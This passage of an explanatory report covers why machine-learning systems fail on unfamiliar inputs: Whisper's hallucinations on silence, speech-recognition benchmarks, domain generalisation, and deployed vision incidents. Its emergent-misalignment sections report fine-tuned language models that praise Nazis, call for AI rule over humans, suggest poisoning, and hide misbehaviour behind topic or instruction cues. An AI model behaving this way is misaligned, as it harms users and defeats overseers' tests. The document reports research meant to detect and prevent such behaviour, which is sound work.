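Researchers have proposed that the hallucinated phrases come from video captions in the training data. The wording strongly supports this, since subtitling credits hardly ever appear outside subtitles, and one of the Swiss German transcripts ended with such a credit. A caption file may well show a credit or a thank-you while music plays, which would give the model examples of text paired with no speech. Radford and colleagues found many misaligned transcripts in their data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation, because the company hasn't released the training data. Koenecke and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns what OpenAI did with Whisper after training it.

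Captions explain which phrases appear but not why the decoder writes anything at all. Zolkepli and others attribute the output to the implicit language model. When the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder still assigns probabilities to words, and common phrases score highly. Barański and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They cut or extended 200 sound files to new lengths. When a file still produced text, the text was different in about 70 to 80% of cases, so the sound itself had little effect on the wording. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced the failures by altering the decoder's internal activity, which also suggests that the decoder is involved. None of these studies ran the more direct test of training two designs on the same audio, one with an implicit language model and one without.

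Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Zolkepli's results show that even closely related models can differ in this way. A smaller version of Whisper repeated itself on only 17.2% of clips that he had collected because large-v3 repeated itself on them.

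The evidence on what triggers the failure is better, because researchers have triggered it in experiments. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the results with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds.

Long pauses might therefore explain why Whisper hallucinated more often for people with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the control group (1.2%). On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that Koenecke and colleagues fitted to the segments, a difference of that size raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. But pauses are probably not the whole explanation, because speakers with aphasia also said four fewer words per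 segment on average. In the model, shorter utterances lower the odds, and a difference of four words lowers them by about 20%, which nearly cancels out the effect of the pauses.

Engineers can change the behaviour through training data, but the obvious method, adding audio without speech, can make a model worse at transcribing real speech. The Malaysian company Mesolitica fine-tuned a smaller version of Whisper on a mix that included such audio. According to Zolkepli, this cut the share of speech-free clips for which the model produced words from 80.7% to 9.3%. But the model had also become less likely to write anything, and the share of short spoken phrases it got right fell from 68.0% to 41.1%.

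Zolkepli also tried adding the opposite kind of example. He made 22,845 synthetic recordings of voices saying the phrases Whisper most often produces by mistake, labelled them with those phrases, and fine-tuned 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they used these recordings. The recordings reduced false output on speech-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. The best model produced words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, but its average character error over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The phrases in the test were synthetic too, so some of the improvement in recognising them may come from training on artificial voices.

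### Accents, telephones and overlapping talk in 2026

The best-known early evidence that recognisers serve some speakers worse is a 2020 study led by Allison Koenecke, which found higher word error rates for African American speakers in five commercial systems (recounted in *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026). Whisper's error rate on the CORAAL interviews is 16.2%, less than half that of the LibriSpeech-trained model but six times Whisper's rate on audiobooks. Part of the gap between the interviews and audiobooks comes from the kind of speech, since Whisper also had error rates of 13.8% and 17.6% on two sets of telephone conversations.

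*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildASR, a newer benchmark meant to separate such factors. It uses recordings of real people in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The seven recognisers tested averaged 5.7% error on clear read speech. The table gives the best and worst system for several groups of speakers and for very short utterances. The rates for Chinese are character error rates, because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

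| Test speech | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| English, non-native accents | Scribe V1, 2.2% | Qwen2-Audio, 6.8% |
| English, speakers over 50 | Whisper large-v3, 0.2% | Nova 2, 2.9% |
| English, children | Gemini 3 Pro, 18.2% | GPT-4o Transcribe, 29.4% |
| English, fewer than six words | GPT-4o Transcribe, 38.7% | Gemini 3 Pro, 73.9% |
| Chinese, regional accents | Qwen2-Audio, 7.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, 62.5% |
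| Chinese, children | Qwen2-Audio, 23.4% | Scribe V1, 65.1% |

Qwen2-Audio was the worst of the seven on accented English and by far the best on accented Chinese, so an engineer can't assume that a ranking in one language holds in another. People made errors on only 4.7% of the words in the recordings in a check by Tay and colleagues. Engineers can't easily substitute artificial speech for real recordings. When the researchers had a speech synthesiser read the English children's sentences in a childlike voice, Whisper's error rate was 3.7%, compared with 21.7% on the real children.

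Telephone audio raised error rates slightly in some tests and sharply in others. Mobile network coding raised the average error on English read speech from 4.1% to 5.2%, but on Korean conversation it raised the average from 19.5% to 47.6%. Short bursts of noise between phrases had a larger effect. Adding up to five bursts of 0.4 seconds each raised the average error on English conversation from 19.9% to 87.6%. On Japanese and Korean conversation the average passed 100%, which is possible only when systems insert many words.

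Some of these systems accept written instructions, whose wording can also affect error rates. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests to transcribe the same speech. The wording hardly affected the error rates for English, but for Chinese children they had a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points across the ten requests.

Haq and colleagues at the British bank NatWest tested recognisers on people talking over one another, which WildASR leaves out. They recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending, such as how much they had paid a shop last year, and degraded the recordings in several ways. The recognisers' average word error rate was 6.0% for clean recordings, 12.9% for telephone quality and 20.0% with competing voices in the background.

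Differences between British accents were mostly smaller than that. In ten of 11 set-ups, the best and worst of four accent groups were between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points apart. Each group had only about 20 to 26 speakers, so a few unusual voices could account for gaps of that size. The exception was Qwen3-ASR. When it received each whole recording before transcribing, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%, in line with the other groups. Setting it to process the audio in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might, nearly doubled the Scottish figure to 22.2%, while the other groups' figures rose by less than three points.

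Newer recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also hallucinate on noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 clips of noise, a few of which contained speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and Seed-ASR, which all make few errors on clear speech, produced text for 25.2%, 29.3% and 25.2% of the clips. Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate how reliable the sound is and to use that estimate while transcribing, which reduced the rate to 4.5%. They chose clips likely to cause false transcripts, so the rates in everyday use should be lower.

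### What testing could have caught

A simple test would have revealed Whisper's behaviour on silence before release: running the model on recordings without speech. Public collections of such recordings had existed for years, and nobody would have had to transcribe them, because the correct output is always empty. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on speech with added noise. It did better than the 14 other models in the comparison in loud pub noise, but this test did not measure how it handles noise without speech.

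Word error rate, the standard measure, discourages researchers from testing recognisers on silence because it divides by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when nobody speaks. Speech collections also tend to leave silence out, because their makers cut recordings to the parts where somebody talks. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for obvious hallucinations and endless repetition. He found them in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which takes whole clips from YouTube, and in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to speech.

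Hallucinations barely change the average word error rate, even on recordings where they occur. The segments in the audit contained about 189,000 spoken words, and each run produced about 156 transcripts with hallucinated text. If each of these transcripts had ten extra words, the 1,560 extra words would add 0.8 percentage points to the word error rate. A rise from 12.0% to 12.8% looks like slightly less accurate speech recognition. By comparison, Whisper's advantage over the LibriSpeech-trained model on the same kind of measure was more than 16 points.

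Word error rate also gives every word the same weight. If a customer asks "How much did I spend in the last sixty days" and the transcript has "sixteen" for "sixty", the error rate is 10%, but the bank's assistant adds up the wrong period. Haq and colleagues found this confusion repeatedly, and found that recognisers got the name of a common British shop right in only 56.3% of cases. A bank could find such errors in advance by separately scoring the words its assistant depends on.

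Engineers can also foresee failures on children's speech, accents and telephone lines if they have recordings of each and report the results separately. But the number of tests grows quickly. Haq and colleagues' 11 set-ups, four accent groups and six sound conditions already make 264 combinations, and the trouble with Scottish speech appeared in only one set-up.

This kind of testing predicts how often a recogniser will hallucinate and which phrases are likely, but not which words it will falsely attribute to a particular speaker. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the recording about bread and peanut butter through Whisper a second time, the transcript no longer mentioned a mixing bowl but included an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

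## Experiments that change the training to change what the model does elsewhere

OpenAI made Whisper better on unfamiliar voices by collecting more varied speech, but engineers often can't collect examples of every setting where people will use a system. They can still change the loss, what the model learns to predict, or the instructions attached to each training example. To test such a change, researchers train one model with it and one without, then compare them on inputs that differ from the training data.

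### Special methods against ordinary training

Suppose engineers have photographs of cows from three farms and want a classifier that works on a fourth. Ordinary training pools the photographs and minimises the average loss. Methods from domain generalisation, the field that studies this problem, also use the record of which farm each photograph came from. Invariant Risk Minimization, for example, looks for features on which the same final layer works best at every farm. If green ground predicts "cow" well at one farm and badly at another, the method should stop using it.

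Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. They used seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, and held out one source at a time for testing. They tried every method with 20 random choices of settings per test. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out source for ordinary training and four of the other methods.

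| Method | What it adds | Settings chosen on familiar sources | Settings chosen on the hidden source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | Makes the features' averages and correlations alike across sources | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | Blends examples from different sources | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| Invariant Risk Minimization | Looks for features on which one final layer is best everywhere | 66.0% | 69.2% |
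| Group DRO | Gives more weight to sources with larger errors | 65.5% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They attribute this to a larger network, more distortion of the training images and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak version of ordinary training.

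One experiment compared Invariant Risk Minimization with ordinary training on images of handwritten digits, whose colour was a misleading clue in the source held out of training. With settings chosen on the training sources, Invariant Risk Minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen using labelled images from the held-out source, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. The method could reduce reliance on colour, but accuracy on the training sources didn't show which settings would do so, so engineers had no good way to choose them.

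The finding later held up on different benchmarks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), which tested three other methods designed to counter shortcuts. None beat ordinary training on all five tests, and one, which trains a deliberately biased network and then concentrates on the examples it gets wrong, did worse on four. Li and colleagues were promoting an alternative, but they chose every model's settings by the same rule, using only familiar data.

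### Classifiers that model the whole image

Their alternative changes what the model learns to predict. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given its label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The sum runs over all possible labels y′. Suppose the training photographs show equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Suppose also that 99.9% of the cows and 0.1% of the camels have a cow's outline, and that outline and ground are unrelated within each species. The combination of a cow's outline and sand then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995 among cows and 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 among camels. For a photograph with both, the classifier therefore gives "cow" a probability of about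 98%. The outline outweighs the ground because it goes with the label more consistently.

An ordinary classifier could learn the same weighting, but its loss does little to push it that way. Once it uses the grass to give "cow" a probability of 0.999, the loss on that photograph is 0.001, and the gradient barely moves the weights towards using the outline. A generative model must also model the legs, horns and everything else in the picture, so its loss stays high until it has learned them. Li and colleagues checked this on online comments. For comments that fitted the shortcut, the gradient soon almost vanished in the ordinary classifier but rose slightly over training in the generative one.

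The image classifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture. Each classifier adds noise to the photograph, uses the model to predict that noise once for each label, and picks the label that gave the smallest error. The text classifiers pick the label that makes the words most probable.

The table gives accuracy on familiar data and on the hard cases in each test. Waterbirds, for example, contains pictures of land and water birds, usually on matching backgrounds. Its hard cases are the group of mismatched pictures on which a model does worst.

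| Test | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, generative | Hard cases, ordinary | Hard cases, best of three earlier methods | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, blond hair in faces | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, later satellite images of the worst region | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
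| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative image models had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary ones had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On the comments, where both kinds of classifier had the same architecture and size, the generative classifier kept its advantage on the hard cases. It also lost more than ten points on familiar comments, a loss many engineers would not accept.

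An image classifier with 1,000 categories would also have to run the diffusion model at least 1,000 times per photograph, which Li and colleagues say currently takes too much computation to be practical. The generative method's advantage also depends on the data. In a simulation with one intended feature, one shortcut and many noisy features, a simple generative method relied very little on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. When the researchers made the intended feature less reliable, the generative method did worse on both familiar and shifted data. If no cow in the training photographs stood on sand, p(sand | cow) would be close to zero, and Bayes' rule could favour either label for a cow on the beach.

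### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training a language model in one area can change its behaviour in another. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the example didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, said that AI should rule over humans, and suggested poisoning an annoying husband, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

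The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system. The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of the effect. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

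Two controls narrowed down the cause. In one, the researchers kept the coding requests but replaced the answers with secure code, and the misalignment did not appear. In the other, they kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model again answered unrelated questions normally. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it also mattered whether the user had asked for it.

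The control with the teaching requests was less reassuring for a newer model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3%.

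### Whether researchers had expected it

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes their summary that the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

The survey mixed real and invented results, which was a sensible precaution because people who know an outcome tend to find it obvious. But it took place after the experiment and measured surprise rather than forecasts, so it can't show how many researchers would have predicted what fine-tuning on insecure code would do. The team had not predicted the result. They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding".

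### Replications with other training data

Other researchers soon found the effect outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice had none. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

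Replications in 2026 report higher rates of misaligned answers than the original study. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after advice about extreme sports. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across its models and subjects, but training on good advice rarely produced misaligned answers.

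These percentages aren't directly comparable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 sets of training data. They point out that the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Models with similar overall rates also behaved badly in quite different ways, so an engineer can't tell from a score of 27% alone whether to expect deception or dangerous advice.

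Screening the training data for harmful content won't reliably prevent the problem either. *Position* (2026), a paper sceptical of research that describes models in human terms, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. Training on odd tastes in art made 5.88% of coherent answers misaligned, and training on tastes such as toilet humour made 4.52% misaligned. The paper compares these rates with 4.01% in another group's experiment with insecure code. It concludes that many kinds of unusual data can cause the effect, even without malicious content.

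*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick, lasting cure disappeared, and they could make a model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Engineers who trusted the first result would have credited the content of their examples for an effect that came mostly from their length.

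### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a legitimate request for insecure code can keep training on that code from spoiling a model's other answers, engineers might add such a request on purpose. Two teams tried this independently in 2025 and gave their papers the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then tested the model without it.

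One simple experiment trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered correctly in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on other topics. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

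Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction leaves training with less to change. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that word falls from 6.9 to 0.1, so the gradient does little to make Spanish more likely in general. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then reduced the model's general tendency to use Spanish about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, and they could not explain why.

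The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded each training example, the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. The same sentence also reduced misaligned answers with two other sets of training data, one of them about unpopular tastes in art. A similar instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not reduce misaligned answers.

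Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against a shortcut. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and no other review was. The test data reversed this relation. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation that engineers must already know about the shortcut to write such an instruction.

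They also proposed a way to choose the instruction before training: try several on the untrained model and keep the one that most strongly produces the bad behaviour. In four experiments, the correlation between the strength of this response and the instruction's later success was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour, so the rule couldn't rank them, although some worked well. Small differences in wording also mattered. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked for stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, for emergent misalignment, candidate instructions often failed to produce bad advice in the untrained model, perhaps because it refused harmful requests.

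### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues examined whether such remedies remove misalignment or only confine it to certain inputs. They asked models the usual questions, both unchanged and with some feature of the training data added, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Training | Usual questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
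| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment, which fits the low rates on the usual questions. The rates on questions with a cue vary widely. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid the misalignment but left it largely intact. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards removed nearly all of it.

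The cue can be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then answered the usual questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was given a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. None were misaligned when the same remark was about a road trip. An engineer who tested the model only on general questions would not have seen the problem.

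An inoculation instruction can itself become a cue for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. The team trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads the model to call itself Hitler when a question asks for a certain format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added during training, seven of the ten copies did so in at most 1%. But putting the same instruction back at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the behaviour back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero in some copies to as high as 90% in others, although the copies differed only in their random seed. Another inoculation instruction caused far fewer problems, so the team treats these figures as illustrations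 of what can happen.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced an ordinary instruction with an invented word introduced at an earlier stage of training. Every instruction containing the word raised misalignment at test time. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent this, which suggests the model had learned to react more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

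Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, which, unlike the models in most of these experiments, learn from answers they have written themselves. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with GPT-4.1 and a set of deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they repeated the inoculation instruction at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the effect of similar instructions, but the same approach did not substantially reduce misaligned answers in Qwen3-32B.

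Wichers and colleagues also tested whether inoculation made models more willing to misbehave on request, and it did in two of six. Inoculating data that contained no bad behaviour did not significantly harm the skills they were training, so engineers could use the method as a precaution, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

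Engineers can also leave the examples alone and intervene in the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to a direction v in that space. To remove the concept, the program subtracts the part of h that lies along v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. If the program does this throughout fine-tuning, training can't lower the loss by strengthening that concept and has to fit the examples in some other way. The engineers switch the subtraction off after fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues used this kind of concept removal in 2025 to prevent unintended generalisation, as Hunter, Terry and colleagues note in *Predicting how model propensities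 generalize out of distribution* (2026). Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) aims to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected internal features during fine-tuning.

There is good evidence that suitable directions exist. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it became misaligned and found a direction they call a "toxic persona", because text by or about unpleasant characters activates it. They made the original model misaligned by pushing its activity along this direction, and suppressed misalignment in misaligned models by pushing the other way. In both cases they limited the push so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

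However, they needed models that were already misaligned to find that direction, and they narrowed 2.1 million candidates to ten by testing the effect of each. Engineers who want to prevent a failure nobody has seen have no such models to compare. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting its persona direction before any misaligned model exists, then testing it against random directions. *An Emergent Mirage*, by contrast, finds only limited evidence that misaligned models share a stable internal signature. Even a direction found in advance helps only if the engineers already suspect which concept the training will strengthen.

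### How often engineers knew in advance

Engineers can change a model's behaviour on shifted inputs by changing its training, but they could not always predict which change would work. Li and colleagues had a reason to expect generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts, and their five tests supported this. There were also reasons to expect the domain generalisation methods to work, but those methods gained almost nothing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid emergent misalignment by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that behaved better elsewhere while fitting the narrow training data equally well.

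Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the changes from a description of the experiment, without seeing any results, and its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. How a model behaved when instructed to show the trait, without any training, was a better predictor of how training would change its other traits (0.58). Results from fine-tuning the other two models were the best predictor (0.71).

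Some of the changes were counterintuitive. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish. Based on which traits go together in people, the training was forecast to reduce compliance with harmful requests. The team ran each combination only once, so part of the forecasting error may be random variation.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested a narrower kind of prediction: whether fine-tuning on a particular dataset would make a particular model clearly worse in a particular respect, such as deceptiveness. They scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the problem arose than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Seventeen leading language models scored between 48% and 65%, and a purpose-built system reached 80%. In that system, a language model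 rates how strongly and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each problem arose in earlier experiments and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning.

The system made these forecasts for datasets and models that were absent from its own training data, much as an engineer with a new model would have to. But it forecast answers to multiple-choice questions, and every dataset had about 1,000 examples. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

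## Deployed vision systems: what went wrong and what could be corrected

Records of deployed systems include inputs that no researcher chose, what people did with wrong outputs, and what the maker or operator changed afterwards.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a surveillance system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun. Taki Allen, 16, was eating from it with three friends after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

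The software came from Omnilert. Staff had cancelled its alert as a false identification more than ten minutes before armed police arrived, but the officers had not seen the cancellation. The lawsuit names Omnilert, the school system, the school board, the police department, the principal and a school safety officer.

According to the complaint, the software misread the movement of Allen's hands, but this doesn't explain why it made the error. To learn more, engineers would have to run the model on the same footage, changing one thing at a time, such as blanking out the bag or lowering the hands, and see when the alert disappeared. They could then retrain the model on similar scenes. The school system could prevent another armed response sooner, without changing the model's weights, by sending every cancellation to the officers who receive the alerts.

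### Misread plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, use Flock cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and raise an alert when a plate matches one on a list of wanted vehicles. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), the police reviewed 1,427 alerts for cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony. In 71% of them, the camera had misread the plate. The cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8.

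None of the misreadings led to a traffic stop, because Roseville requires its officers to verify each alert, though California law does not. Flock blamed the errors on how the town had set up the cameras. To avoid recording drivers' faces, Roseville photographs cars only from behind, which the company says makes the readings less accurate. If Flock is right, a customer's privacy choice changed the model's inputs after the engineers had finished.

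The 71% figure is a share of alerts, not of plates. If the cameras read ten million plates over the period, for example, the 1,013 false alerts would amount to about one per 9,900 plates. Most alerts can still be false at that low rate, because wanted cars are also rare. A gun detector in a school with the same rate of false alerts would have an even larger share of false ones, because real guns there are much rarer than stolen cars on a main road.

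Police can also stop the wrong person when a camera reads the plate correctly. An internal audit in Los Angeles found that police had stopped 161 innocent people in two months after alerts from plate readers. TechSpot reports that a primary cause was outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions. If the owner of a stolen car gets it back and nobody updates the list of stolen cars, a correct reading of the plate still triggers a false alert. Retraining the model can't fix such errors, and Roseville's 71% doesn't include them.

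### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

In an older case, a model mostly avoided wrong answers by declining to answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede and colleagues at Google, 2020) reports on a study of a screening system for diabetic retinopathy in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system checked the photographs for signs of the disease. In earlier tests it had performed about as well as specialists, and it could return results in minutes, while patients had been waiting weeks.

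The system rejected photographs it could not grade reliably, which amounted to 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so some photographs came out dim or blurred. Nurses retook them, sometimes repeatedly, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image they thought they could read themselves. Under the study's rules, a patient whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

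Rejecting doubtful images is a sensible defence against images unlike the training data, but its drawbacks depend on how many such images arrive, which the laboratory tests had not measured. The researchers corrected the procedure by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

### Waymo's average record

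Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors with trained models, detailed maps and staff who can assist remotely. Waymo has compared its cars' crash rates over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five areas. It counted every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault, and found 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total.

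If 841 is 82% of the crashes human drivers would have had, they would have had about 1,026, and Waymo had about 185. The other rows of the table come from Waymo's published figures by the same calculation.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
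| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

A company has an obvious interest in such a result, but an independent study supports it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception.

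Waymo's cars could handle some rare situations very badly and still have a low average crash rate. They had 185 injury crashes over about 271 million miles, or 0.68 per million miles, compared with 3.78 for human drivers. If one mile in 100,000 contained an unusual situation in which Waymo's injury crash rate was 100 times the human average, the fleet would have driven about 2,710 such miles. At 378 crashes per million miles, those miles would have produced about one crash, too few to notice in the total.

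The average also covers only the driving the cars did. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. An earlier version of Waymo's data page describes the human crash rates as benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways, but the cars' most public failure of 2026 happened on freeways.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, trouble with roadworks began the following April. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how the cars learned of closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the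 San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

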